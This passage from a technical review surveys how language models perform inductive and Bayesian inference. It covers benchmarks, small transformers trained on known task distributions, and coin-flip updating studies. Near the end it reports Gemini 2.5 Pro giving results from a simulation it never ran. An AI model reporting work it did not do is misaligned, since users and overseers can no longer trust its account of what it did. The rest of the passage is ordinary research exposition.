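Only "ba" changes, so the function turns an "a" that follows "b" into "b", and this rule fixes the output for strings of any length. The guarantee holds only if the model knows the class, the window size and the alphabet, which the prompt supplies. Without that information, a rule with an exception for three-letter strings would also fit the six examples.

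Each function also has a unique shortest set of rules, which Hua and colleagues compare with the model's rules. Recall is the share of the correct rules the model found, and precision is the share of the model's rules that are correct. Compatibility is the share of problems on which the model's rules reproduce every example. Combining these measures can distinguish a compact rule from a lookup table, because a model that turned each example into its own rule could reach full compatibility but would have low precision.

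OpenAI's o3-mini was the strongest of the models tested. With a window of four, four letters and three rules, it found between 63% and 73% of the correct rules, depending on the class. Its compatibility was 10% on two classes and 30% on the third, while the other five models scored zero on all three. With a window of two, its compatibility on input strictly local functions was 90%. It averaged 5.7% on the 1,080-question leaderboard, largely because the hardest problems carry much more weight. A gentler weighting of the same results gives 33.9%. These figures are for models available in early 2025 and are weak evidence about current ones.

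Compatibility fell steeply when the prompt contained more distinct examples, but much less when it repeated the same examples. Hua and colleagues conclude that the models' inductive reasoning is fragile, since more data should help or at least do no harm. However, one wrong output fails a problem, so a stray rule that affects only long strings can pass on a small sample and fail on a larger one. Larger samples are therefore a stricter test, which may account for some of the drop.

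InductionBench can show that a model failed to find a rule when the evidence left only one possibility. Once only one function fits, every prior that allows it leads to the same prediction, so the test doesn't depend on how the hypotheses are weighted. But because no uncertainty remains, the test can't show how a model divides its confidence when several functions still fit.

### Preferring the simplest explanation

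A benchmark can also leave several explanations open and give the most credit to the simplest, following Occam's razor. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, did this with the INABHYD dataset. They generated a tree of invented categories, with subcategories, properties and members, and hid some of the facts. They then gave the model the remaining facts and some observations that follow from the hidden ones, and asked for hypotheses to explain the observations.

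In one question, rompuses, sarpers and gergits are kinds of dalpist. Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper and Jerry is a dalpist, and all three are rainy. The hidden fact is that dalpists are rainy. A model could also propose that rompuses are rainy, sarpers are rainy and Jerry is rainy. This explains every observation, but it takes three hypotheses and doesn't predict whether gergits are rainy.

Both answers count towards weak accuracy, which requires only that the hypotheses explain the observations. Strong accuracy requires an exact match with the hidden facts. A quality score divides the average number of times the explanations use each proposed hypothesis by the same average for the hidden facts. "Dalpists are rainy" explains three observations and scores 1. In the other answer, each hypothesis explains one observation, so that answer scores 1/3.

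Every model that Sun and Saparov tested with one hidden fact and a single level of categories exceeded 80% on both kinds of accuracy. With several hidden facts, accuracy dropped below 50% for nearly all of them once the tree had two levels. GPT-5.4 and o3 did better than the older Llama 3 70B. Their weak accuracy was often nearly perfect on small trees, but their strong accuracy was clearly lower and fell faster as the trees grew. Some models repeated observations as hypotheses, or added a rule for a subcategory that a broader rule already covered.

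Eight worked examples from trees of the same size improved strong accuracy and quality on the larger trees. Examples from one-level trees made no significant difference. The models may have learned from the same-size examples how to search a deep tree, or which kind of explanation the questions required.

In *INDUCTION*, Batzoglou (2026) tested newer models with logical formulas and found a similar gap. Each problem shows several small collections of objects and their relations, with some objects labelled as members of an unknown category. The model has to write one formula that picks out those objects in every collection. In a version with some facts missing, a formula is valid if some way of filling them in makes it fit. GPT-5.4 solved 93.5% of these problems, but only 64% with a formula at most 25 symbols longer than the one used to create the problem. When all the facts were visible,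 the best model, Grok 4, solved 50.7%.

Batzoglou also took formulas that were correct on the original collections and tested them on new ones. Short formulas stayed correct far more often than long ones, many of which had patched together separate cases. This is a practical reason to reward simplicity, and it helps distinguish finding a rule from fitting the examples. But Batzoglou drew the hidden formulas from about 200 short templates, so a preference for short formulas matched how the problems were generated. That preference would be less useful if the true rules were often long.

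Rewarding simplicity therefore introduces a prior, even when a benchmark doesn't state one. Sun and Saparov come close to stating theirs. They justify their quality score by assuming that theories with fewer assumptions are more probable, then describe the score as independent of the particular prior, but this holds only for priors that favour fewer assumptions. Three graduate-trained annotators agreed with the score's top choice on 79% of questions, but they had been instructed to prefer concise hypotheses, so their agreement doesn't show that such hypotheses are more likely to be true.

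Priors that agree on which theory is simplest can still lead to very different predictions. Suppose two theories explain the observations equally well. The simpler one implies that gergits are rainy, and the other implies that they are not. If the simpler theory is twice as probable, the chance that gergits are rainy is 67%. If it is a thousand times as probable, the chance is 99.9%. Either prior would lead to the same choice of theory and the same score.

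## Small models trained on a known distribution

An experimenter who trains a model from scratch can choose which rules generate the training data and how often each rule occurs. Those frequencies are the prior, so the experimenter doesn't have to judge how much more weight a simple rule deserves than a complicated one. Most of these experiments train a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, only on sequences generated by the chosen rules.

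The posterior predictive has the lowest possible average log-loss when its prior matches the way the tasks arise. Here the experimenter guarantees that match, and training lowers the network's log-loss, so the posterior predictive is the target of training. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) states this as a theorem about the best possible predictor. A real network may fall short of it, but the experimenter can calculate the right probabilities for any prompt and measure the gap.

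### Two predictors with different priors

Experimenters often draw a limited set of tasks from a broad distribution and train the model on that set alone. This gives two natural reference predictors, both of which follow Bayes' rule. The memorising predictor's prior covers only the training tasks, so it cannot infer a new one. The generalising predictor's prior is the full distribution, including tasks that never came up in training.

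Linear regression shows the difference. Each task is a hidden list of coefficients, w. An example pairs an input x with an answer y, which is w·x (the sum of each coefficient times the matching input number) plus random noise with variance σ². These experiments usually train on squared error instead of log-loss, so the best prediction is the average answer under the posterior. Each predictor therefore averages w over its posterior and applies the result to the new input.

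For training tasks w₁ to w_M, the memorising predictor's estimate is

ŵ = sum over i of pᵢ × wᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²),

where Eᵢ is the sum of squared errors that task i makes on the examples. If the coefficients come from a standard normal distribution, the generalising predictor's estimate is

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where X holds the example inputs, one per row, y holds their answers and I is the identity matrix. Statisticians call this ridge regression. With a single coefficient, it reduces to the sum of x × y divided by the sum of x² plus σ².

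Suppose the training set contains only two tasks, with slopes of 1 and −1, and σ² is 0.25. Each predictor gets two examples, which happen to contain no noise, and predicts the answer for x = 3.

| Task | Examples (x, y) | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor | Answer without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope 1, in the training set | (1, 1), (2, 2) | 3.00 | 2.86 | 3 |
| Slope 2, new | (1, 2), (2, 4) | 3.00 | 5.71 | 6 |

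On the new task, a slope of 1 fits the examples badly, but −1 fits them far worse, so the memorising predictor puts almost all its weight on 1. More examples would not change its prediction, but would bring the generalising predictor's closer to 6. On the training task, the memorising predictor does better because it gives no weight to slopes such as 0.95, which cannot occur there.

### The number of training tasks

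In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) asked which of these predictors a trained transformer resembles. Each task had eight coefficients, and each prompt held up to 16 examples. They varied the number of training tasks but kept the total number of training sequences at 128 million.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's error closely followed that of the memorising predictor. The transformer did very well on those tasks and poorly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, both approached ridge regression, but the transformer did so with far fewer tasks. With enough tasks, it matched ridge regression on new ones.

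Raventós and colleagues enlarged the training batches up to fourfold so that the transformer trained on each task more often, which should make memorising easier. With 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, this moved its predictions away from ridge regression, as expected. With 32,768 tasks or more, it moved them closer to ridge regression. The threshold therefore lies between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and doubling the number of training steps gave the same result. The move towards ridge regression is surprising because the memorising predictor always has the lowest possible training loss, so the transformer was improving on new tasks without minimising its loss on the training tasks.

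The transformer also did better than a memorising predictor with a blurred prior, which Raventós and colleagues used to test whether the transformer had stored the training tasks imprecisely and blurred them together. They put a small cloud of possibilities around each training task and chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. They also tested tasks midway between two training tasks. A transformer trained on 32 tasks did no better on these than the memorising predictor, while one trained on 32,768 tasks did as well as ridge regression.

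The threshold rose slowly with the number of coefficients, from roughly 2¹⁴ tasks with eight coefficients to 2¹⁵ with 16 and 2¹⁶ with 32, even though the number of tasks needed to cover the whole space rises exponentially. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse.

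Raventós and colleagues call the transformer's behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian because it departs from the best predictor for the training tasks. Its predictions fit those of ridge regression, which also follows Bayes' rule but with a broader prior. The label therefore reflects the choice of prior and doesn't mean that the transformer failed to weigh the evidence.

### When a model switches

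Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the same two predictors in three settings:

- In balls and urns, each task is an urn with its own mix of ball types, and the model predicts the next ball from earlier draws. The memorising predictor works out which training urn the balls came from. The generalising predictor counts each type and adds one to every count. If there are eight types and four of the first ten balls are red, it gives red a probability of 5/18, or 28%.
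- Linear regression works as described above.
- In classification, each task is an item with a fixed label of 0 or 1. The prompt shows noisy copies of several items with their labels, then asks for the label of one of them. A model can recall the label from training or find the matching item in the prompt.

In all three settings, a larger number of training tasks favoured the generalising predictor. With an intermediate number, models generalised early in training and memorised later. Wurgaft and colleagues explain both effects as a trade-off between fit and complexity. The memorising predictor fits the training data better but has to store every task, so it is more complex. Their formula for the trade-off is

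log odds of memorising over generalising = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK,

where N is the amount of training, ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in average loss, and ΔK is the penalty for its extra complexity. Early in training the penalty dominates, so the model generalises. The advantage in loss then builds up and can eventually outweigh the penalty. With more tasks, the penalty is larger and the switch comes later.

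Wurgaft and colleagues estimated each predictor's complexity by measuring the compressed size of the code and data it needs. They then fitted three constants (α, γ and an exponent β inside the penalty) to the models' predictions. The formula gives each predictor a weight, and the weighted average of the two predictors should match the model's output. The match was very close, and in linear regression the formula accounted for 97% of the variance on average.

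The fit is strong evidence that these models' behaviour lies between the two predictors, but the evidence for the cause is weaker. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that a program's compressed size may not reflect how hard it is for a transformer to implement. They fitted the formula only to prompts from training tasks. Its weights depend only on the training, so under the formula a half-memorising model would stay confident in the training tasks even when none of them fits the prompt.

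Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute a 2023 finding by Raventós and colleagues, that models above the threshold moved only towards ridge regression. Their own balls-and-urns models drifted slowly towards memorising even with many training tasks, so the threshold could partly reflect how long training lasted. The formula does allow models to generalise indefinitely if there are so many tasks that the two predictors give nearly the same answers.

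### What the two strategies look like inside a model

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) traced both strategies to particular circuits. They trained two-layer transformers on ten-state Markov chains, sequences whose next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had its own table of transition probabilities. To find the parts that mattered, they disabled connections between components one at a time and measured how much the predictions changed.

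The generalising models used an induction head, a circuit that interpretability researchers had found in language models. The first attention layer records, for each state, the state before it. The second layer uses these records to find earlier occurrences of the current state, then averages the states that followed them.

The memorising models used what Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. The first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring states, and the second averages these codes over the whole sequence to produce a task vector, a compact record of which chain the sequence seems to come from. A later component combines this vector with the current state to produce the prediction. When Gibson and colleagues inserted the task vector from a sequence of chain B while the model was processing chain A, the model predicted with B's transition probabilities. Further tests suggested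 that the vector represents the posterior over the training chains.

These circuits complicate the distinction between inference and pattern completion. The induction head finds earlier matches and averages what came next, which resembles pattern completion but also gives the best possible prediction for an unfamiliar Markov chain. The circuit that explicitly represents a posterior over hypotheses fails on new chains. Finding a circuit that matches and copies therefore doesn't show that a model's predictions are superficial.

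The type of circuit does not always determine the strategy. In a simplified network with no induction head, a task recognition head also learned to generalise, provided the task vector was large enough and the training set contained enough chains.

The transformers' strategy changed at two thresholds in the number of chains. Below about 94 chains, they memorised without forming an induction head. Between 94 and roughly 7,000, they generalised first and memorised later. Above that, Gibson and colleagues expect generalisation to last indefinitely, because the network can't store and retrieve so many chains. This could reconcile the two earlier studies, since one experiment may have been above its upper threshold and the other below. But the figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation from how the delay before memorising grew with the number of chains.

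The lower threshold seems to depend on how quickly the network learns the induction head relative to how quickly it memorises the chains. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the induction head without changing the network's design, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorising by telling the network which chain it was seeing, the threshold rose about tenfold.

Akyürek, Wang and colleagues had earlier found similar circuits for richer patterns (*In-Context Language Learning*, 2024). They trained models on strings from randomly generated automata, simple machines that emit symbols as they move between states, and tested the models on strings from new automata. The transformers' predictions resembled those of a method that counts which symbols came after earlier occurrences of the last few symbols. But there is no known efficient way to calculate the exact posterior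 predictive for these automata, so they could compare the models only with approximate methods.

Other families of rules do have an exact solution. Kazemian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Induction Heads*, used cellular automata, grids in which each cell's next state depends on its neighbours. For rules with an element of chance, the exact predictor is

P(next state y) = (times y followed this neighbourhood + α) / (times this neighbourhood occurred + V × α),

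where V is the number of possible states and α is a constant set by the prior. On rules they had not met in training, two-layer transformers came within about 0.007 bits of it.

### Too many tasks to memorise

Agarwal and colleagues ruled out memorising by giving the model a new task in every training sequence. They study inference under controlled conditions, using tests they call Bayesian wind tunnels. In one test, a hidden one-to-one mapping, or bijection, pairs 20 inputs with 20 outputs. The prompt reveals the pairs one by one, and the model predicts the output for each new input.

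All bijections are equally likely in advance. At position k the model has seen k − 1 pairs, which rule out k − 1 outputs. The bijections that still fit are spread evenly over the remaining outputs, so for V possible outputs

P(output) = 1/(V − k + 1) for each unused output, and 0 for each used one.

At the first position, each of the 20 outputs has a probability of 5%. At the eighteenth, three outputs remain, each with a probability of one third. Agarwal and colleagues summarised each prediction by its entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The correct entropy is log₂(V − k + 1), which falls from 4.32 bits at the first position to 1.58 at the eighteenth.

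There are 20! (about 2.4 × 10¹⁸) bijections, and training covers fewer than ten million of them, so a test bijection is almost certainly new and memorising the training set would help little. The model can still get the exact answer without weighing every bijection, by crossing off the used outputs and dividing the probability equally among the rest. Matching the exact answer therefore shows that the model's probabilities are right, but not that it represents the hypotheses.

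The hidden Markov task is harder to solve with a shortcut. A system moves at random among five hidden states, and each state emits one of five symbols according to its own probabilities. Every sequence begins with a header that gives the transition and emission probabilities, but the model still has to keep track of which state the system is probably in.

The exact method, the forward algorithm, alternates between updating the probability of each state with Bayes' rule when a symbol appears and adjusting it for a possible change of state. For example, a simpler system might have two states, A and B, and keep its state 90% of the time. State A emits the symbol x with probability 0.8, and B emits it with probability 0.2. If both states are equally likely at first and x appears, the probability of A rises to 0.80. The system may then switch states, which lowers this to 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1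 = 0.74. If x appears again, Bayes' rule raises it to 0.92.

Every training sequence uses new transition and emission probabilities. Even if these are rounded coarsely, there are more than 10⁴⁰ possible systems, so the model can't rely on a particular one having appeared in training.

Agarwal and colleagues compared four types of network. A transformer can use attention to access any earlier token. Mamba and the older LSTM process tokens in order and carry forward a fixed-size summary, which Mamba updates more selectively. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) receives the whole prompt at once but has neither attention nor a running summary. They also tested associative recall, in which a network must retrieve the partner of a given cue from a list of pairs. The table gives the average gap between the model's entropy and the exact entropy for the bijection and hidden Markov tasks.

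| Network | Bijection, gap in bits | Hidden Markov, gap in bits | Associative recall, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | – |

The LSTM did well on bijections, which only require keeping a list of used outputs, but failed when it had to update a belief about a changing state. This supports the view that Bayesian inference involves several separate abilities. However, Agarwal and colleagues trained each network in only one way, and they note that other training methods might narrow the gaps.

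Transformers tuned for each task came closer, with gaps of 0.003 bits on bijections and 0.000075 bits on hidden Markov sequences. Two different distributions can have the same entropy, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared the probabilities directly and found a divergence of about 0.001 bits or less on both tasks. The transformer tuned for hidden Markov sequences had trained on 20 predictions per sequence. On sequences with 50, its average gap was only 0.029 bits, and the error grew gradually, with no jump after the twentieth prediction. This suggests it had learned a procedure it could keep repeating.

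### Choosing between kinds of rule

In the bijection task, the hidden rule is always of the same kind. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026), a coin flip decides whether the rule is a rotation, which adds the same number to every input and wraps around at 16, or any bijection of the 16 numbers.

The first pair fits both kinds of rule equally well. If the rule is a rotation, that pair also fixes every later answer. Under an arbitrary bijection, the second pair would fit the same rotation only one time in 15, and the third only one time in 14. After k pairs that fit a rotation, the odds in its favour are therefore

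15 × 14 × … × (17 − k) to 1.

The probability of a rotation rises from 50% after one pair to 93.8% after two and 99.5% after three. The prior determines the exact strength of this preference for the simpler rule (Occam's razor), because the coin flip gives half the total weight to the 16 rotations and spreads the other half over about 20 trillion bijections.

Dalal and colleagues ran the test with ordinary numbers and with symbols whose meanings changed in every prompt. For rotations, a header gave the order of the new symbols, so the prompt still contained all the information needed. They also tested several other kinds of rule:

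| Possible rules | Numbers, gap in bits | Changing symbols, gap in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations or any bijection | 0.12 | 1.28 |
| Multiplication by a constant or any bijection | 0.03 | 1.17 |
| Swaps or any bijection | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Swaps or three-cycles | 0.077 | 0.076 |
| ax + b or any bijection | 1.11 | – |

In a swap rule, if 3 becomes 9, then 9 becomes 3. In a three-cycle rule, the numbers form loops of three. The model can recognise both without arithmetic by matching symbols it has already seen, and changing the symbols did not hurt its performance. Changing the symbols did make the model fail on rotations, although a Bayesian reasoner would be unaffected. The model still correctly ruled out outputs that had been used, but it gave almost no weight to the possibility of a rotation. The reference shows which part of the inference was missing, as well as the failure on rotations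 that an answer key could show.

Increasing the model from 2.8 million to 316 million parameters reduced the gap only to 1.17 bits. The gap was 0.009 bits when the unfamiliar symbols kept the same meanings throughout training. Another model learned to use the header to translate the symbols with 100% accuracy, but one that had to translate and then add reached only 18.6%, so the difficulty was in combining the two steps. The failure on ax + b is less conclusive, because Dalal and colleagues didn't try the gradual training schedule that had helped with rotations.

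### Why the method stops at small models

These results depend on the training distribution as well as the network. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, found that including more extreme tasks in training helps a model identify unusual tasks later, but makes it generalise less well when training data are scarce. Experimenters can make the distribution very broad, for instance by training on data from random programs, but they know the reference distribution exactly only because they chose it.

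Nobody can calculate the posterior predictive implied by a deployed model's training data. Its developers may know what text they used, but that text isn't divided into tasks with known frequencies. The small models show that transformers can match Bayesian inference closely on some tasks, but not that a model trained on web text does so.

Dalal and colleagues also ran the swap test on deployed models. OpenAI's GPT-4o had an average gap of 0.60 bits, compared with 0.011 for their own small model. They caution that they could see only part of each deployed model's distribution. The prompt also stated that the rule was a bijection without mentioning swaps, whereas the reference used a prior of one half for swap rules. After three pairs, one of which confirms a swap, the reference probability of a swap rule is 95%. A reasoner who started with a prior of one in a thousand would correctly arrive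 at 1.7%, but the test would count the difference as an error.

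## Deployed models compared with textbook statistics

When Dalal and colleagues tested GPT-4o on swap rules, they couldn't tell whether its errors came from poor inference or from a different prior. Other researchers have tried to reduce that doubt with problems from introductory statistics. They generate data from a simple process, such as a biased coin, put the data in a prompt, and compare the model's prediction with the answer from Bayes' rule. The method works on models already trained on web text because it requires no knowledge of the training data. But the model's prior may still differ from the one the researchers choose.

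### The coin-flip reference

Suppose a coin lands heads with an unknown probability θ. A uniform prior gives every value of θ between 0 and 1 the same weight. After k heads in n flips, the weight of each value is proportional to θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n − k). Averaging θ over these weights gives

P(next flip is heads) = (k + 1) / (n + 2).

Seven heads in ten flips give 8/12, or 67%, slightly below the observed 70%. Like Wurgaft and colleagues' generalising predictor for urns, the formula adds one to each count, as if the reasoner had already seen one head and one tail. Other priors from the same family, the Beta distributions, also act like imaginary flips. If the prior has mean m and is worth s flips, then

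P(next flip is heads) = (s × m + k) / (s + n).

The uniform prior has a mean of 0.5 and counts as much as two flips. Someone who thinks most coins are nearly fair might have a prior with the same mean that counts as much as 100 flips. After seven heads in ten flips, someone with the uniform prior should answer 8/12, or 67%, while the person with the stronger prior should answer 57/110, or 52%. Both answers follow Bayes' rule.

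In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave language models 50 prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". They took the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" as the next word and rescaled them to sum to one. They tested models from the Gemma 2, Phi, Llama 3.1, Mistral and OLMoE families with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Most came as both base models, which have only been pretrained, and instruction-tuned models, which have been trained further to follow requests. They also tested the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

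With no flips in the prompt, every model favoured heads. When a sentence in the prompt stated how often the coin landed heads, the base models still mostly gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%, whatever the stated rate. The instruction-tuned models followed the stated rate somewhat better, especially when it was 0% or 100%.

Actual flips had more effect. As few as three brought the predictions much closer to the coin's true bias, and more flips improved them further, but a gap remained after 100. Within the Pythia series, larger models were no better at using the flips, and the largest was often worse than the smaller ones.

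### A poor prior or poor updating

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models broadly follow Bayes' rule and that most of their error comes from poor priors. Their conclusion can be tested because a prior's influence fades at a predictable rate. The table shows three predictors that all update correctly but start from different priors.

| Prior | Before any flips | After 3 heads in 10 | After 25 heads in 100 |
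|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 33% | 25% |
| Favours heads, worth 2 flips | 70% | 37% | 26% |
| Favours heads, worth 100 flips | 70% | 66% | 48% |

The weak preference for heads has almost disappeared after 100 flips, so a large gap at that point requires either a very strong prior or an error in updating. Because the model's first answer is 70% under both the weak and the strong prior, the initial preference for heads is not enough to show that the prior caused the later errors.

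Gupta and colleagues tested updating more directly with a coin that landed heads 75% of the time for 50 flips and 25% of the time for the next 50. Ordinary Bayesian updating did not fit the models' predictions well. A version that discounts older flips fitted much better. It multiplies the existing counts of heads and tails by a discount factor γ before adding each new flip, so setting γ to 1 gives ordinary updating.

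The fitted values of γ ranged from 0.31 to 0.91. Many of these imply a very short memory, although Gupta and colleagues describe the discount as slight. In the long run, the discounted counts add up to only 1/(1 − γ) flips, which is about eight for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B (γ = 0.88) and about two for the instruction-tuned version (γ = 0.47). At the lower value, a single head after a long run of tails would raise the predicted chance of another head from almost zero to 53%. A predictor with a uniform prior and full memory would give 2% after 100 tails and one head.

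In *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025) found the same pattern with dice and with draws from a normal distribution. The best-fitting γ was below 1 for all six models they tested. They split the error into the distance between the model and the best-fitting forgetful predictor, and the distance between that predictor and the true probabilities. The first distance was usually less than 13% of the total, so they concluded that the models update soundly and that most of the error comes from the second.

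That conclusion depends on how they divided the error. The second part includes any error caused by forgetting, even though forgetting is part of how the model updates. It also includes errors that any predictor would make before seeing enough data. However, forgetting is sensible if the process might change, as it did halfway through these sequences, because recent flips are then better evidence of what comes next. A memory of two flips is harder to justify when the prompt describes an ordinary coin.

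Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured how much evidence a model treats as supporting its prediction. With a uniform prior, one head in two flips and 20 heads in 40 both give a 50% chance of heads on the next flip. One more head raises the first prediction to 60% but the second only to 51%, so the size of the change shows how many flips' worth of evidence the earlier prediction reflects.

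Researchers tested nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They gave each model the same 64 coin flips, either as a full list or as the totals of heads and tails. A Bayesian reasoner would count both as 64 flips. The models updated as if the list contained between 20 and 53 flips and the totals between 9 and 151, depending on the model and the question. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. A different prior can't explain why the same evidence counts for more in one form than in the other, so at least part of the error is in updating.

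The same study also helps explain why the base models seemed to ignore statements about the coin's bias. Li and colleagues compared the model's prediction for the next flip with its answer when asked how many of the next 100 flips would be heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, the listed flips strongly affected the next-flip prediction, while a stated rate had almost no effect. The reverse was true for the question about 100 flips, so the model had taken in the stated rate even though the next-word test didn't detect it.

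### Belief updates over a conversation

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, tested how models update when the evidence arrives over many turns of a conversation. They used seven instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. *BayesBench* has four environments: coin flips, film recommendations, judgements about social conflicts, and medical triage. (*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) describes a different benchmark with the same name, which tests estimates of magnitude.)

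In the coin environment, the prompt describes a coin with an unknown bias, and each turn reports one flip. When the researchers want a prediction, they include the running totals and ask the model to predict the next flip by answering A or B. They record the probability the model assigns to the letter for heads, then swap the letters and average the two results, because models sometimes give one letter a higher probability regardless of its meaning. Each run has 100 flips from a coin that lands heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. The reference probability of heads after k heads in n flips is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

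The models usually moved in the right direction, and the larger ones distinguished the three coins more clearly. But the smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones often moved towards 0% or 100% when the reference was near 25% or 75%.

A strong prior belief that coins are fair could explain the smaller models' caution, but not the larger models' behaviour. After 75 heads in 100 flips, a prior centred on 50% and worth 100 flips gives a prediction of 62.5%, compared with 74.5% from the uniform prior. With a Beta prior, the prediction always lies between the prior mean and the observed share of heads, so a prior centred on 50% can't give a prediction above 75%.

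The larger models may have been overconfident, or they may have been choosing the best answer. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, always answering "heads" is right 75% of the time, while answering "heads" on a random 75% of flips is right only 62.5% of the time. A model trained to give the best answer should therefore put nearly all its probability on one letter, even if it estimates the chance of heads correctly. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that their questions don't measure a model's internal belief directly, but they treat the extreme probabilities as overconfidence. They point to OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and became less so with further training.

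*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger pretrained models also updated more consistently with Bayes' rule, with a correlation of 0.906 between consistency and the logarithm of model size. But every model in that study changed its probabilities too little. The results of the two studies are compatible because one measured how pretrained models weigh statements and the other asked instruction-tuned models to pick a letter.

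The difference from the reference also depends on how the flips are grouped into messages. For Qwen 2.5 3B, it averaged 26 points with one flip per message, 15 with ten and 18 with all 100 in one message. The evidence was the same each time, so this variation comes from how the model handles the format.

The film environment adds a second step. The model gets descriptions of four types of user and up to 50 ratings from a new user, then has to infer the user's type and predict that person's rating of another film. Samanta and colleagues replaced the film titles and genres with neutral labels so that the model couldn't rely on prior knowledge of films. They measured the distance from the reference on a scale from 0 to 100. From the smallest Llama model to the largest, the distance fell from 61 to 45 for the user's type but rose from 28 to 53 for the predicted rating.

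Some gap is unavoidable, because the prompt gives only average ratings for each type while the reference uses the full distributions. This difference in information doesn't explain why the gap in predicted ratings grew with model size. The larger models may have failed to use what they had inferred about the user, as Samanta and colleagues suggest. But the ratings question also asks for a single letter, so these models may again have concentrated their probability on the best answer.

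The other two environments have no exact Bayesian reference. Samanta and colleagues instead check whether the model judges the same facts differently when they are presented differently. Models were less likely to blame someone in a social conflict when talking with that person than when they only read the same account. In the medical environment, models judged between 54% and 95% of urgent cases to be emergencies, even when the patient described the symptoms accurately.

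### Reasoning before answering

The coin experiments record a model's prediction before it writes out any reasoning. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) compared immediate answers like these with answers that models gave after reasoning at length.

The first test was whether the models' stated probabilities were consistent with each other. In separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date and an 88% chance that it would not. Someone who bought a bet paying $1 on each outcome at those prices would spend $1.23 and always get back $1. Such errors were common across separate conversations but much rarer when the model could see its earlier answers, occurring in 10% of 30 scenarios for Gemini. A model that sees its first answer can subtract it from 100% to get the second, so consistency here is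 only a minimum requirement for the tests that follow.

One of those tests is 20 Questions, in which the model tries to identify a hidden animal. Filbry and colleagues built the reference from the model's own judgements, because there is no agreed probability that, for example, an otter "lives in water". For each candidate animal, they asked the model how likely each answer would be, then multiplied the probabilities of the answers it had received. If the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.8 for one animal and 0.9 and 0.2 for another, the first should be four times as likely. They compared the result with the model's direct judgement of how well each animal fitted all the answers. The test shows whether a model combines its judgements consistently, but the judgements may be wrong.

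ProteinWorld has an external reference because the prompt gives both the prior and the exact distribution of every attribute. Its proteins, attributes and experiments are fictional. In one example, four proteins are equally likely at first, and an experiment measures an attribute as −1.47. The probability density of that value is 0.354 for the protein Xylocorein, 0.012 for Nebulase and practically zero for the other two. Xylocorein's posterior probability is therefore 0.354/(0.354 + 0.012), or about 97%.

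| Protein | Exact posterior | Gemma 4 31B, no reasoning | Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xylocorein | 96.7% | 64.3% | 96.7% |
| Nebulase | 3.3% | 35.7% | 3.3% |
| Thalassogen | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cryovitin | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Both of Gemma's answers would match an answer key, but the one without reasoning makes Nebulase about eleven times too likely. Newer models without reasoning typically answered this way, while older ones often did no better than guessing. In both environments, models without reasoning ended up giving the true answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments did.

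With reasoning, the newer models came close to the exact posterior in ProteinWorld regardless of how many experiments they had seen. Their reasoning showed the correct formula for each protein, and the remaining errors were mostly in arithmetic. In 20 Questions, the best model was mostly consistent for up to ten questions. But in that game the researchers used token probabilities for the models without reasoning and asked the reasoning models to state their probabilities as numbers, so some of the improvement may come from the change in method. The ProteinWorld comparison doesn't have this problem, because all the models stated numbers.

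A harder version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula for the probabilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified computer simulation as the method needed, but in one example it reported results from a simulation it had never run, giving a probability of 85% for a protein whose true probability was 26%. When it could run Python code, it wrote a correct simulation and gave 27%.

### Why the studies disagree

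The three studies give different impressions of how well language models update, but they differ in almost every part of the design.

| | Coin flips in prose | BayesBench coin flips | ProteinWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Small base and instruction-tuned models | Instruction-tuned models up to 70B | Newer and older models, some with reasoning |
| Evidence in the prompt | A list of flips | Flips and running totals | Measurements and their distributions |
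| Form of the answer | Next word | A or B | A probability for each protein |
| Prior in the prompt | None | "Unknown bias" | Stated exactly |
| Main finding | Initial preference for heads, then updating with forgetting | Small models too cautious, large ones too extreme | Large errors without reasoning, almost none with it |

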